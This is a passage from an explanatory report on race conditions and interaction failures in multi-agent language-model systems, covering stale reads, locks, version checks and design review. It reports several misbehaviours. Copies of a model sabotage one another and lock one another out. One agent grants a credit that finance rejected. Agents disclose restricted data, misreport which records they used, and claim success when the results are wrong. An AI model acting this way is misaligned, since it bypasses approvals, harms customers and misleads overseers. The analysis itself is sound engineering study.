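3. The second Enactor started a clean-up that deletes plans much older than the one it has just applied. At the same moment, the first Enactor reached DynamoDB's main regional address and replaced the newer plan with its old one.
4. The clean-up deleted the old plan, which was now in use. This removed every network address for the regional service and left the system in a state in which no Enactor could apply another plan.

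The first Enactor had checked its plan only once, before it started, and the result was out of date by the time it reached the regional address. This stale read led to an overwrite. AWS had protected each update so that two Enactors could not mix their plans at one address, but this protection did not cover the earlier check.

Connections began to fail at 11:48 PM. Engineers had to repair the records by hand, and customers could connect again between 2:25 and 2:40 AM. Other services took much longer to recover, partly because of an overload like those in the previous section. A system that manages AWS's physical servers had to renew its leases on them, but there were so many servers that leases expired before it could finish, which added work to its queue. Engineers eventually limited the incoming work and restarted parts of the system. AWS says the whole event ended at 2:20 PM on 20 October.

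An Enactor normally finishes quickly, so the fault appeared only after an unusual delay. Language-model agents normally have a long gap between checking and acting, so one that checks a plan once and then works through a list of changes could make the same mistake without any unusual delay.

### Bug reports from agent frameworks

Developers of multi-agent systems have reported similar problems. *Understanding Issues, Causes and Solutions in Open-Source LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Rehman, Kashif and colleagues, 2026) identifies 944 reports about multi-agent systems among 22,848 closed problem reports from 21 open-source projects. In one report about Adk-python, Google's toolkit for building agents, several agents ran in parallel, but the final record lacked some of their contributions. The researchers call this state loss. In another Adk-python report, events from parallel agents became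 mixed together, which the researchers class as a concurrency issue.

A related type, state inconsistency, accounts for 36 of the 944 reports, or just under 4%. It covers agents that see different versions of the same information, sometimes because of timing, but also updates that fail to reach the next agent for other reasons. In the researchers' example, an agent often can't see what the previous agent stored, which could happen even if the agents worked strictly in turn. The 36 reports are therefore not a count of races. The true number of races could also be higher, because people report the problems they notice and a lost update may produce no error message.

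Khan looked more closely at several frameworks. In deer-flow, an agent application from ByteDance, a to-do list was visible while the agents worked but disappeared when they finished, because a later step had returned an empty value for it. LangGraph, the framework that deer-flow uses, keeps only the last value it receives unless developers tell it how to combine values. Khan classes this as a silent lost update, but it was probably not a race. The step that erased the list came later in the workflow, so the loss did not depend on timing, and an ordinary test could have caught it.

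If two LangGraph steps write to the same field in parallel, the framework stops with an error unless developers have told it how to combine the values. Khan found this error message in reports or proposed code changes from 34 outside projects, so developers evidently build workflows that trigger it. One report describes a false alarm in which the parallel steps wrote to different fields. When the conflict is real, the error prevents a silent overwrite, so these projects are not 34 examples of lost data.

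Letta, a system in which several agents can share a block of memory, provides a clearer example of a race. In each of six rounds, Khan asked four agents to add their next step to a shared plan at the same time. Of the 24 additions, 18 disappeared without an error. The six that remained amount to one per round, as we would expect if the last agent to save overwrote the others' additions. Letta's documentation warns of this and advises giving each agent its own section.

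*S-Bus* (Khan, 2026) reports a separate experiment in which four agents wrote to one shared record, and overwrites occurred in all 20 trials. Both experiments deliberately made the agents write at the same time. They show that the fault occurs reliably when agents collide, but they don't measure how often that happens in normal work.

A related race can occur within a single agent. LangGraph's standard tool for carrying out an agent's requests starts all requests from one turn at once. Khan asked models to launch a database in five steps, from creating it to opening it to live traffic. GPT-4o mini requested the steps in the right order, but they took effect out of order in 22 of 30 runs. In some of those runs, the database opened to traffic before it had been created. Llama 3.2 had the problem in 2 of 30 runs. Claude Haiku 4.5 never did, because it requested one step at a time.

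The tools in this test were simulations with artificial delays, so the exact rates mean little. The more important finding in practice is that the transcript always listed the results in the order of the requests, so someone who read only the transcript would have concluded that everything had happened in the right order.

### How common are these races?

Much of the disagreement about frequency concerns MAST, a taxonomy of 14 ways multi-agent systems fail. Cemri and colleagues published it in 2025, based on traces from seven frameworks. Yang and colleagues cite failure rates from this work of 41% to 86.7% on popular benchmarks, and report that 36.9% of the failures were classified as "inter-agent misalignment". These figures describe systems from 2025 or earlier, so we can't use them to estimate how often current agents fail.

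Yang and colleagues attribute the misalignment to stale reads and inconsistent state. They reason that an agent often seems to misunderstand or ignore other agents when it is working from old information. If they are right, better prompts would do little for more than a third of the failures, and developers would have to control access to shared records instead.

However, the 36.9% covers a whole category of failure and is not a count of races. It appears in a table that matches categories of failure with likely causes, and Yang and colleagues call their argument a conceptual mapping. An agent can misread or ignore a message even if the agents take strict turns and share no files, so assigning the whole category to races overlooks such cases.

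Khan argues that races are largely absent from existing taxonomies because current benchmarks rarely make agents compete for the same records. To test this, Khan converted the public MAST traces into lists of reads and writes and searched them for stale reads. Khan found none in the 600 traces that could be converted, so the true rate among such traces is unlikely to exceed about 0.6%.

This is better evidence than the table because it comes from the traces themselves, but it has gaps. The 600 traces are 48% of the 1,242 in the public collection. Most of the missing ones come from a single framework, AG2, whose logs the software mostly could not interpret. Khan suspects that these systems also lack shared records, but did not check. The conversion also identified each record partly by the name of the tool that accessed it. If one agent read a file with one tool and another agent changed it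 with a different tool, the file may have counted as two records, which would hide a stale read.

Few of the 600 traces contained the basic pattern in which one agent reads a shared record and another later changes it. Finding no stale reads in the traces counts against the claim that races explain MAST's misalignment category, but it can't show that races are rare where agents do share records.

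The two papers are closer on this point than they first appear. Yang and colleagues limit their claim to systems with shared, changeable information. They also argue that current benchmarks can't distinguish failures of ability from failures of timing. This flaw is a good reason to build better benchmarks, but it also undermines their use of existing benchmark results to show that races are common.

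Another benchmark, Silo-Bench, provides somewhat stronger evidence. In 37.2% of its failures, agents submitted an answer too early, and in another 29.9% they failed to reach a consensus. These look more like timing problems. But an agent that submitted early may have had no way to detect that others were still working, which would clearly be a race, or it may have detected this and submitted anyway, which would be closer to a shortcut.

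Khan's other experiments suggest that a system's design matters far more than the choice of model. Khan found that in six of 16 common ways of arranging agents, one agent can read a field while another changes it in the same round. When agents in these six arrangements ran at the same time, stale reads occurred in all 20 trials of each. They never occurred in the other ten arrangements, and the results were the same for three different models.

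Khan also built six workflows based on public templates and ran each 100 times. The five without a shared workspace had no stale reads in 500 sessions. In the sixth, a planner, an executor and a monitor shared a workspace, and 90 of the 100 sessions contained at least one stale read. These agents took turns, so the stale reads occurred because agents did not always check the workspace again before acting.

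Even the 90% figure is weak evidence of actual damage. In one of these sessions, the executor read an instruction to plan and carry out the organisation of a digital file system. The planner then reworded the instruction to say that the executor should continue carrying out that work. This meets the formal condition for a stale read, but the executor would probably have done much the same thing with the new wording.

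The experiments and bug reports therefore indicate that races are common when several agents work on the same records at the same time, and rare or impossible otherwise. Neither paper establishes how often races lead to mistakes in companies, and Khan acknowledges that the rate in live systems is unknown. Parallel coding agents are probably the most exposed, because they already work on shared files and can take a long time between reading a file and saving it.

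A company could measure the risk in its own systems by recording which version of a customer record or file each agent read and which version was current when the agent acted. This would give the rate of stale reads without assuming that writes are independent. To find out how many stale reads matter, the company could rerun a sample of the affected decisions with the current version and see how often the agent chooses differently.

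## What prevents race conditions between agents, and at what cost?

Developers are now adapting for agents the methods that database engineers have long used to prevent race conditions. We can compare these methods using the two coding agents from the previous section. Agent A writes new code in `main.py` that calls the function `f_A` in `utils.py`, while agent B renames that function to `func_A`.

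### Locks

A lock reserves a record while an agent is using it. In the standard scheme, two-phase locking, an agent takes a shared lock on everything it reads and an exclusive lock on everything it changes, and keeps them until it finishes. Several agents can read a file under shared locks, but no agent can change it in the meantime. In the example, A locks `utils.py` when it reads the file, so B can't rename the function until A has saved `main.py`. B can then find the new call and update it.

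Locks make agents wait, because an agent can hold its lock through minutes of reasoning. Suppose every agent needs the same exclusive lock and holds it for a share f of its working time. Only one agent can hold the lock at a time, so any number of agents together can do at most the work of 1/f agents that never wait. If f is 0.4, the limit is the work of 2.5 agents.

In January, the code-editor company Cursor published an article on coordinating large numbers of coding agents (Willison, 2026). Cursor had used a lock to stop two agents from claiming the same task in a shared coordination file. With the lock, twenty agents got only as much done as two or three would, and they spent most of their time waiting. The formula above would give this result if each agent held the lock for a third to a half of its working time. Some agents also did not release the lock, failed while holding it, or changed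 the file without taking it. Software that takes and releases locks automatically would prevent most of these mistakes, but agents would still have to wait for the lock.

Locks can also cause deadlocks, in which two agents wait for each other. Suppose B searches every file for calls to `f_A` before renaming it. B now has a shared lock on `main.py`, and A has one on `utils.py`. A can't save `main.py` until B finishes, and B can't save `utils.py` until A finishes. The system has to cancel one of them and undo its work. In *CoAgent*, Lyu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) counted 0.81 deadlocks per trial when they gave pairs of agents conflicting tasks. Agents are prone to deadlocks because they often read a whole code repository or list every running service before changing anything.

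### Version checks

Optimistic concurrency control lets agents work without waiting and checks for conflicts when they save. Suppose agent A reads version 7 of `utils.py` and then edits `main.py`. If `utils.py` has reached version 8 by the time A saves `main.py`, the system rejects the save, and A has to reread `utils.py` and redo its work. The system must check the files A has read as well as the one it is changing. If it checked only `main.py`, it would accept the save, because no other agent has changed that file.

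The drawback here is repeated work. If other agents write to a file r times per minute and A needs T minutes for its task, the chance that A finishes without a conflict is exp(−rT), as in the previous section. If A starts over after each rejection, it needs exp(rT) attempts on average. With one write every ten minutes, a two-minute task takes about 1.2 attempts, while a 30-minute task takes about 20, or ten hours of work.

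Cursor replaced its locks with version checks and found the checks simpler and more robust, but still ran into "deeper problems" among agents that had no hierarchy. In *Verified Detection*, Khan recommends locks where wasting model time is worse than missing collaboration. Both methods can prevent a race by discarding a contribution, so the absence of races doesn't show that all the work was kept. In Khan's workflow with an editor and a reviewer, locks and version checks each dropped the reviewer's change in every session, after the model had done the review.

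Version checks can miss outdated reads by agents that save nothing. In another of Khan's workflows, one agent wrote a support ticket twice, and a second agent read the first version and passed the task on. The system checked versions only when an agent saved a change, so it did not detect that the handoff relied on an old version of the ticket.

However, many rejections are unnecessary. If B had only corrected a comment, `utils.py` would still have a new version number, and A would have to start again. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (2026) distinguishes checks for freshness from checks of a predicate, a condition that the planned action depends on. For A, the predicate could be that `utils.py` still contains `f_A`. For a $25 credit, it could be that the customer has received no more than $15 so far this quarter.

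A predicate check avoids needless retries, but whoever writes it has to know which conditions matter. Suppose B changes `f_A` to return cents instead of dollars. The function still exists, so A's code would pass the predicate check but produce amounts a hundred times too large. A freshness check would have rejected A's code.

### Separate copies and later merging

Coding agents can each work in their own copy of the files and combine their changes later. Git, the usual tool for tracking versions of code, supports this with separate working folders called worktrees. In the example, the code works in both A's and B's copies. Git merges them without reporting a conflict because the agents changed different files, but the merged code is broken. Separate copies postpone this race until the merge, where a test can find it.

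*Effective Strategies for Asynchronous Software Engineering Agents* (Geng and Neubig, 2026), cited by Yang and colleagues, reports an experiment on PaperBench, a benchmark in which agents write code to reproduce a research paper. Agents with separate copies scored 63.3%, compared with 55.5% for agents without them and 57.2% for a single agent. A language model, GPT-5 mini, judged the code, and the percentages are scores rather than the share of tasks completed.

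Geng and Neubig's system, CAID, has a manager agent and several engineer agents. It used two engineers on PaperBench, and all the agents in this comparison used Claude Sonnet 4.5. The manager divides the work into parts and identifies which depend on others. It assigns a part only after the engineers have finished and merged everything that part needs. In our example, it would wait for the renamed function before assigning `main.py`, or give both files to one engineer. Each engineer tests its own code before submitting it. If git finds a conflict, the engineer that submitted the change has to fetch the latest version and resolve the conflict.

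In the version without separate copies, the engineers shared one folder, and the manager gave them different files and warned them not to interfere with each other. This was not enough on PaperBench, where the manager had to work out the program's structure from the research paper. It worked better on Commit0-Lite, where agents complete Python libraries whose files already exist. On that benchmark, a single agent scored 53.1%, four engineers sharing a folder scored 56.1%, and four with separate copies scored 59.1%.

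These results suggest that separate copies help, but how the manager divides the work may matter more. Two CAID runs on the same library had different pass rates, 8.7% and 34.3%, mainly because the manager assigned a crucial file in only one of them. Because runs can differ this much, the three-point gain on Commit0-Lite could partly be chance.

CAID also took 15% longer than a single agent on PaperBench and cost about twice as much. On Commit0-Lite, it took more than twice as long and cost over four times as much. Four engineers worked in parallel, but merging and testing still happened one change at a time. Adding engineers did not solve this, and eight did worse than four on Commit0-Lite. However, a single agent could not match CAID by working longer. When Geng and Neubig doubled its step limit, its scores hardly improved, and some fell.

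Anthropic combined separate copies of the code with locks when it had many Claude agents build a C compiler. Anthropic says each agent had its own copy and claimed a task by writing a small file to a shared folder. UT Austin course slides show that the agent then records the claim in git. If two agents claim the same task, git rejects the later submission because it does not build on the latest version.

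Each of Anthropic's locks covers a single task, so an agent can hold one for hours without stopping the others, whereas Cursor's agents all had to use the same coordination file. But Anthropic's locks only prevent duplicate work, so two agents with different tasks can still edit the same code. Futurum Group's *Truth or Dare* notes that Anthropic reported frequent merge conflicts, which the agents had to resolve through git.

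### Undoing completed steps

A company can't give each agent its own copy of a running cloud service or a customer's bank account. With compensation, agents change the real records immediately, and the system undoes steps that turn out to be wrong. In the coding example, the system could change `func_A` back to `f_A`, let A finish, and then redo the renaming to include A's new call. Database engineers call a series of steps with prepared undo actions a saga.

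Preparation for an undo has to come before the change, because nobody can restore a deleted database without a copy. In Lyu and colleagues' system, each tool that changes something therefore has three parts: one saves whatever an undo would need, one makes the change, and one reverses it.

Some actions cannot be undone. A second email can correct a mistaken one, but the customer may already have acted on the first. A company can ask for a mistaken payment back, but the customer may have spent the money, and the request is a new transaction that can also fail. The safest option is to delay such actions until no other agent can invalidate the reasons for them, but if agents work for hours, a customer may wait hours for a refund.

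Payment services often accept an idempotency key, a unique code that ensures a repeated request takes effect only once. If an agent loses the connection and retries a $25 payment, the key prevents it from paying twice. It would not stop the refund race, because the support and billing agents would send separate requests with different keys.

### S-Bus: tracking what agents have read

A version check needs to know what each agent has read. S-Bus, a system by Khan, works this out without asking the agents. They read and save all shared records through one server, which keeps a log of every record an agent fetches and its version. When the agent saves a change, the server does the following:

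1. It blocks all other saves for a moment.
2. It compares the version of each record in the agent's log with the current version.
3. It checks that nobody else has changed the record the agent wants to save.
4. If all versions match, it saves the change. Otherwise it rejects the change, and the agent has to read the records again and retry.

The block lasts only during these steps, so no agent waits while another reasons. In the coding example, the log shows that A fetched version 7 of `utils.py`, and the server rejects A's change to `main.py`.

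Khan tested this with four agents that designed a data-processing system. Each agent wrote one part and read all four. Without the check, 590 of 639 saves relied on an outdated version of another part, compared with none of 638 when the check was used. The check rejected about one save for each one that succeeded, so the agents often had to retry.

Retries become a bigger problem when agents write to the same record. With 16 agents, the server rejected about 87% of write attempts. If rejections are independent, an agent limited to five attempts succeeds only about half the time, and it needs 22 attempts for a 95% chance of success. A language model might have to redo part of its work before each retry.

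Khan also reports zero corruptions in 884,110 commit attempts, where a commit is a request to save a change. This number is weaker evidence for S-Bus than its size suggests, because most of the attempts come from comparisons with two established databases, PostgreSQL and Redis, which had no corruptions either. Only 427,308 attempts involved a conflict that the software detected and rejected. In one comparison with 200,880 attempts, every agent had its own record and no conflicts occurred, so it did not test conflict detection. Four simulated agents also finished six steps each in about a tenth of a second on S-Bus, which is much too fast for language models, so that comparison evidently tested the storage software with scripted requests.

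The results are good evidence that all three systems do the version check correctly. They can't show whether the log contains everything an agent relied on, because Khan counted a corruption only when the software accepted a change even though the log showed an outdated read.

When agents used or mentioned a record in an experiment with software tasks, they had fetched it during the same step only 26.1% of the time. Otherwise, they mostly relied on what they had read earlier. S-Bus can still detect changes to those records because its log keeps earlier fetches. Counting these, the log covered 99.8% of the records that agents said they had used. But it misses anything an agent learns from a system that S-Bus does not control.

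The 99.8% also depends on whether agents report their reading accurately. Khan had a language model and a human annotator check 400 cases in which an agent might have used a record. Of the uses that agents claimed, the language model marked 32% as false and the human marked 49% as false. Khan concludes that the log covers less than 70% of what agents really use.

Companies should not rely on agents to declare what they have read, because a list that is too long causes needless rejections and an incomplete one lets stale reads through. Searching the agents' text for record names did not solve this, since it found only 7% of the uses the agents reported.

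### CoAgent: letting the model judge the conflict

Locks and version checks treat every conflict alike because a conventional program can't determine whether a change matters to its task. A language model often can, so CoAgent, the system by Lyu and colleagues, notifies an agent of a conflicting change and lets it decide what to repair.

CoAgent puts the agents in a fixed order at the start. They work at the same time, but the result should be the same as if they had worked one after another in that order. Changes take effect immediately. If an agent changes something that a later agent in the order has already read, the later agent receives a notice. It decides whether the change affects its plan and redoes only the affected steps. If two changes to one record arrive in the wrong order, the system undoes and reapplies them without involving the model.

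Suppose B comes before A in the coding example. B's change triggers a notice to A, and A replaces one function name and keeps the rest of its code. If B had only corrected a comment, A could have ignored the notice.

The fixed order also prevents a feedback loop. Suppose one agent must set x to half of y, while another must set y to half of x. If each received a notice whenever the other made a change, they would halve the numbers forever. In CoAgent, only the agent later in the order receives notices, so it corrects its number once and stops.

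Emails and payments are held until every earlier agent has finished. In the refund example, the support agent could pay $25 first. The billing agent would then learn that the ledger had changed and could reduce its own payment to $15.

Lyu and colleagues tested CoAgent on ten pairs of tasks designed to conflict, half of them office work and half repairs to cloud software. They ran each pair ten times per method, using the model DeepSeek v4 flash. In one pair, agent A had to find and repair every service running a faulty version of its software. Agent B had to create a test copy of one service with the same version as the original. A listed the services before the copy existed, and B read the original's version before A repaired it. Without coordination, both agents reported success, but the copy had the faulty version.

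| Method | Average speed over all ten pairs | Time for the test-copy pair | Correct version in the copy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent at a time | 1.00 | 50.2 seconds | Yes |
| No coordination | about 1.5 | 31.8 seconds | No |
| Locks | 1.04 | 53.1 seconds | Yes |
| Version checks | 0.93 | 63.7 seconds | Yes |
| CoAgent | 1.4 | 32.8 seconds | Yes |

Assigning the agents different records would not have prevented this fault, since they already changed different records. With version checks, B had to discard about 32 seconds of work and start again. With CoAgent, B corrected the copy by changing one setting, 6.4 seconds after A's repair.

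Across all ten pairs, version checks used 83% more tokens than running one agent at a time, while CoAgent used 15% more. Without coordination, only 13% of trials ended correctly. CoAgent's share of correct trials was within about five percentage points of the share when running one agent at a time. In 5 of CoAgent's 100 trials, an agent wrongly treated a notice it received as irrelevant.

Since every pair was built to conflict, errors would probably be rarer in ordinary work. But the proof that CoAgent produces a correct order assumes that agents always judge these notices correctly, and they don't. For a rule such as the $40 cap, a check in the payment software would be safer than a model that is usually right. The trials also used only two agents at a time, so they don't show how well the method works when dozens of agents send one another notices.

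CoAgent requires every tool to declare what it reads and changes. An ordinary command line doesn't meet this requirement because it lets agents run any command, so Lyu and colleagues had another agent build suitable tools on request. It built 25 tools over 71 cloud-repair tasks. Agents with these tools solved 63 tasks, compared with 45 for agents with an ordinary command line, and took four-fifths as long. This suggests that restricting agents to declared tools need not make them less capable. The result adds no evidence about races, because the improvement came mainly from tools that pointed the agents towards likely causes of the faults.

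### Edits that pass every check but don't fit together

All of these methods are meant to prevent faults that would not occur if the agents worked one at a time, so they can't correct a mistake that an agent would also make alone. Suppose B adds shipping costs to a price function in `utils.py`, while A adds them to the bill in `main.py`. A version check rejects A's first attempt to save. A fetches the new `utils.py`, overlooks the added shipping costs and saves its code again. This time the check passes because A has fetched the latest version, but customers pay for shipping twice.

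Khan found a similar problem when four agents edited a single record, such as an investment plan. One agent might set the share of equities at 65% and the next at 60%. A language-model judge found contradictions in all 90 final records with version checks and in 77 of 90 without them. The checks may have made the records worse by preserving more of the agents' incompatible contributions. Without them, three-quarters of the contributions disappeared, probably along with some of the contradictions.

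When each agent had its own record, the judge rated all 600 results as coherent, whether or not S-Bus had checked the versions. Either the stale reads did little harm in these tasks or the judge failed to detect the harm. Khan has not compared the judge's coherence ratings with human ratings. The experiments therefore show that S-Bus prevents stale saves, but not that it improves the finished work.

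Finding incompatible edits requires tests or a reviewer that understands what the combined result should do. In Geng and Neubig's test on eight of the Commit0-Lite libraries, the pass rate rose from 55.1% when engineer agents checked only their own code to 60.2% when the manager also reviewed each round of work before merging, but the work took 64% longer. Lyu and colleagues doubt that reviewing merged code is reliable, because a reviewer usually can't tell from the code alone why each agent made its changes.

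## Why do reviews at design time miss these faults?

Most of the remedies described so far only help if someone has realised beforehand that a fault is possible. Companies usually look for faults at design time, when people specify and review a system's roles, rules and permissions before it runs on real work. A reviewer typically reads each agent's instructions, checks what the agent may access and looks at its test results. Such a review would find nothing wrong in the refund example, because each agent may pay up to $25, all of them can read the ledger, and the staff handbook contains the $40 cap.

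There are five plausible reasons why reviews miss interaction failures. Some limit what any review could find, while others only reflect what reviewers usually look at.

### Rules that span several agents

An agent's specification normally covers only what that agent does, but the $40 cap applies to the total that all three agents pay. The individual limits guarantee the cap only if the largest payments they allow add up to $40 or less. If each agent pays $25 just once, the total is $75, and their instructions don't limit them to one payment.

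The company could choose individual limits that do guarantee the cap. For example, support and billing could each have a quarterly allowance of $15 per customer, and retention could have $10. A reviewer could then check each agent separately. However, support would have to refuse a $25 credit to a customer who had received nothing else, even though the cap allows it.

Software engineers also have a method, called rely-guarantee reasoning, for checking programs that share a limit. They write down what each program assumes about the others while it works, then check whether the others' specifications guarantee it. The billing agent assumes the ledger won't change between its reading and its payment, but the support agent's specification doesn't guarantee this, because it lets that agent pay at any time. A reviewer who compared the two would find the race condition at design time, so this first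 reason is mostly a weakness of reviews that examine agents one at a time.

Testing agents one at a time can also miss faults that appear only when they interact. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which groups of four agents chose between two options, such as two investments. The facts that all four knew favoured the wrong option, but each agent also had facts that only it knew, which favoured the right one. A single agent given all the facts chose correctly almost every time. In groups, the majority chose correctly in only 17% to 36% of cases for most models. Groups using Claude Mythos 5 reached about 85%, so the gap depends heavily on the model, but testing a single agent would not have revealed it for any model.

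### Too many orders to check by hand

The refund race had six possible orders because two agents took two steps each. Suppose n agents take k steps each. We can arrange all nk steps in (nk)! ways, but each agent's own steps must stay in sequence. Only one of the k! arrangements of an agent's steps does this, so we divide by k! once for each agent:

number of orders = (nk)! / (k!)ⁿ.

If two agents take five steps each, their steps can interleave in 10!/(5!)² = 252 possible orders. With three agents, there are 15!/(5!)³ = 756,756 orders, and if each of the three takes ten steps, there are about 5.6 trillion.

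People tend to read a workflow as if one agent finished before the next began, and when agents run that way, the race can't happen. Suppose the support and billing agents each read the ticket, read the ledger, look up the policy, draft a reply and pay $25. The cap holds only if one agent pays before the other reads the ledger, which happens in 12 of the 252 possible orders of their steps. In the other 240, the customer receives $50. Some orders occur much more often than others, so these counts don't give the probability of a double payment.

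But most of the 252 orders differ only in steps that don't affect each other, such as looking up the policy. If we keep only the ledger readings and the payments, the original six orders remain. A reviewer can therefore ask what would happen if another agent acted between a reading and the payment that depends on it, instead of checking every order.

Agents choose their steps during the run, which is harder to deal with. The formula needs a fixed list of steps, and a reviewer may not know that an agent will sometimes read the ledger early and rely on that reading much later.

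### Instructions don't settle what a model does

Reid and colleagues use the term "specification-execution gap" for the difference between what someone meant by an instruction and how an agent interprets it during a run. A reviewer who reads only the instruction can't tell how large this gap will be.

Anthropic asked three copies of the same model to rewrite one piece of software, each in a different programming language. At first, none of them knew about the others. Copies of every model tested began to sabotage one another, for example by disabling accounts or repeatedly shutting down the others' programs. The instructions were the same for every model, but how the conflict ended depended on the model. With Mythos 5, 98% of 120 runs ended in a truce. With the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most runs either ended with one agent locking the others out by force or did not settle within four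 hours.

A company is unlikely to solve this by choosing a model that is safe in general. Ma and colleagues ranked their models on each of the five interaction risks, and no model was the safest on all five. The correlation between rankings averaged only 0.36 over the ten pairs of risks, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means unrelated ones. Grok 4.3, for example, misinformed the customer about the discount in only 1 of 15 runs but disclosed restricted data in all nine runs of another test.

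Each model had only 6 to 24 runs per risk, and chance differences in such small samples also lower the correlation. Ma and colleagues estimated this effect by simulation and found that even if two risks had the same true ranking of models, the typical correlation would be between 0.55 and 0.86, depending on the pair. All ten observed correlations were below the typical value for their pair, and six were so low that fewer than 2.5% of simulations produced one as low. There is probably no single ranking of models by safety. But all ten correlations were positive, so a model's good result on one risk is still slight evidence that it will do well on another.

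For four of the five risks, the failure occurred with all ten models. A design reviewer who expected these failures would have been right whichever model the company chose, but could not have worked out how often they would occur. The share of contract reviews sent to the wrong reviewer ranged from 17% to 92%, depending on the model.

A safeguard in the design may also go unused. In the test with restricted data, the specialist agent could ask what the requester was allowed to see, but it never did in 90 runs. A reviewer who found this option in the design might reasonably have considered the risk covered.

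As with the agents that managed servers, the only way to learn how a model interprets an instruction is to run the model, and the results may be out of date as soon as the vendor replaces it.

### Agents that change one another's conditions

An agent's action can have effects that the agent never sees. In *World of Workflows*, Gupta, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can foresee such effects. They used a test version of ServiceNow, software for managing companies' IT requests, equipment and user accounts. The test version contains over 4,000 business rules and 55 workflows that run automatically.

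In one example, an agent assigns two pieces of equipment to an employee. The first assignment gives the employee more than three pieces in total, so a workflow lowers their security clearance. This triggers a second workflow, which takes away any equipment that requires a higher clearance than the employee now has. The agent receives only a message that the assignment succeeded. It then assigns the second piece, although the employee is no longer cleared for it.

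In 67 of the benchmark's 234 tasks, models had to predict which database entries a series of actions would change, without seeing the rules and workflows that caused the changes. A prediction counted as correct only if the table, the field, and the old and new values were all right. The score is the number of correct predictions divided by the number of all changes that were predicted, actually occurred, or both. GPT-5.1 scored 18%, and Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each scored 22%.

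Another 50 tasks come closer to what a reviewer does. The four models tested received a finished series of actions and had to name the rule it broke and the action responsible. They succeeded in 4% to 6% of cases when they saw only the actions and the system's replies, and in 24% to 42% when they had a log of every change to the database.

In another 50 tasks, agents had to carry out about 13 actions without breaking a rule:

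| Model | Completed (replies only) | Completed with no rule broken (replies only) | Completed (with log) | Completed with no rule broken (with log) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 22% | 2% | 32% | 14% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 38% | 6% | 42% | 16% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 32% | 4% | 58% | 30% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 26% | 8% | 36% | 14% |

Missing information explains part of the problem, because every model did better with the log. But even with the log, the models broke a rule in about half or more of the tasks they completed.

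These models date from late 2025, so current ones may do much better. Human reviewers might too, since they can read the rules. But 4,000 rules form about eight million pairs, and the example above depended on how two workflows combined. Software could exclude pairs that involve unrelated records, but a person reading the rules one by one would probably miss many of the remaining pairs.

ServiceNow's rules respond the same way each time, but other agents may not. The number of agents also matters. Anthropic had groups of 10 to 80 agents build a text-based fantasy game over 12 hours. The agents proposed changes to the shared code, which took effect once merged into the main version. As the groups grew, the share of changes that were merged fell, steeply so with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. In groups of 80, the Sonnet agents proposed 876 changes and the Opus agents 980, but they merged few of them.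 The changes often conflicted, and the agents then abandoned them.

A test with few agents can easily miss conflicts that are common in a larger group. Suppose a change has an independent 1% chance of conflicting with the work of each other agent. In a group of ten, the change avoids all nine possible conflicts 0.99⁹ ≈ 91% of the time. In a group of 80, this falls to 0.99⁷⁹ ≈ 45%, even though no agent has become worse.

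The decline is not inevitable, as newer models merged most of their changes even in groups of 80. Agents using Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview did so mainly by keeping to their own files, while those using Sonnet 5 also worked on shared ones. Anthropic also tried assigning roles to the agents or making one the chief executive, but this made little difference. A reviewer who studied only how the agents were organised would have missed the choice of model, which mattered more.

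Agents that use the same model also tend to make the same choices. In an early version of the game experiment, 18 of 30 agents gave their branch of the code the same name. In another experiment, agents shared a system that could handle only a limited number of jobs, and they sent it automatic requests up to 30 times a second. In one run, the system accepted 117 of 2.4 million requests. A reviewer who tested only one agent might have seen its repeated requests as harmless persistence.

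### Rules that nobody wrote down

A review compares a design with its rules, so it can miss a problem that no rule covers. Ma and colleagues encountered this after repairing their five micro-worlds. They ran each repaired version 20 times, and the failures they had tried to prevent occurred in only 3 of the 100 runs. But an auditing agent they had assigned to look for other problems reported some in 30 runs. Ma and colleagues classified 14 of these reports as related risks, 14 as operational failures and two as leads without an established harm.

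In the payments world, the repaired software kept each customer's credits within the $40 cap. However, when finance rejected a credit, an agent in another role sometimes granted it under its own authority, so the rejection had no effect. To prevent this, the company would also need a rule that no role may grant a credit that finance has rejected.

Human employees often follow such rules without being told. Anthropic gives the example of a request to buy new shoes, which implies a size and a budget even if it mentions neither. An agent may pursue the stated goal and ignore what the person left out.

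The 30 reports don't show that unwritten rules are a common cause of failure, because many concern other problems and all the repaired runs used a single model. But this reason differs from the others because a more careful comparison with the existing rules would not help. The reviewer would have to ask what each rule or approval is for, and whether an agent could defeat that purpose while obeying every written rule.

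### What reviewers can know in advance

Engineers have known for decades which kinds of fault to expect when separate programs interact. In the 1980s and 1990s, telephone companies added services such as call waiting and call forwarding, and found that services that worked alone could conflict. For example, a customer might have call waiting and also forward calls when the line is busy. If a second call arrives during a conversation, call waiting should play a tone and call forwarding should send the call elsewhere. The services can't both act, even though each meets its specification.

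In another standard example, a customer blocks calls from their phone to a certain number. Someone then uses that phone to call a friend, whose phone forwards the call to the blocked number, and the call goes through. The credit that one role rejected and another granted is a similar fault. Researchers named such conflicts feature interactions, collected examples and developed ways to check new services against existing ones.

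In 2006, the computer scientist Jeffrey Mogul published a catalogue of what he called emergent misbehaviour in complex software. It includes oscillation, deadlock and thrashing, in which a system spends most of its capacity on overhead. The causes he lists include delayed information and unexpected sharing of resources. The two agents that added and removed too many servers fit this catalogue, as do the agents that flooded the job system.

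Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, developed a method of hazard analysis that treats accidents as failures of control. For each action that a controller can take, analysts consider four ways in which it could be unsafe. We can apply this to the payment of a credit:

- **The agent doesn't pay when it should.** A customer with a genuine claim gets nothing because earlier credits have used up the cap.
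- **The agent pays when it shouldn't.** It closes a ticket with a credit without checking the payment history.
- **The agent pays at the wrong time or in the wrong order.** It pays before another agent's payment appears in the ledger.
- **The agent stops too soon or continues too long.** It keeps paying for complaints that the company's own credit notices have invited.

The last three answers describe the shortcut, the race and the feedback loop from the refund example. Analysts then ask what could cause the controller to act on a wrong picture of the situation, which would lead them to the outdated ledger reading. They can do all this before any agent runs.

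Reid and colleagues similarly argue that failures of language-model agents rarely come without warning, and they list ten risk factors that a company can look for. These include handing over tasks in free text, using the same model for several agents and having no agent check the final result against the original request.

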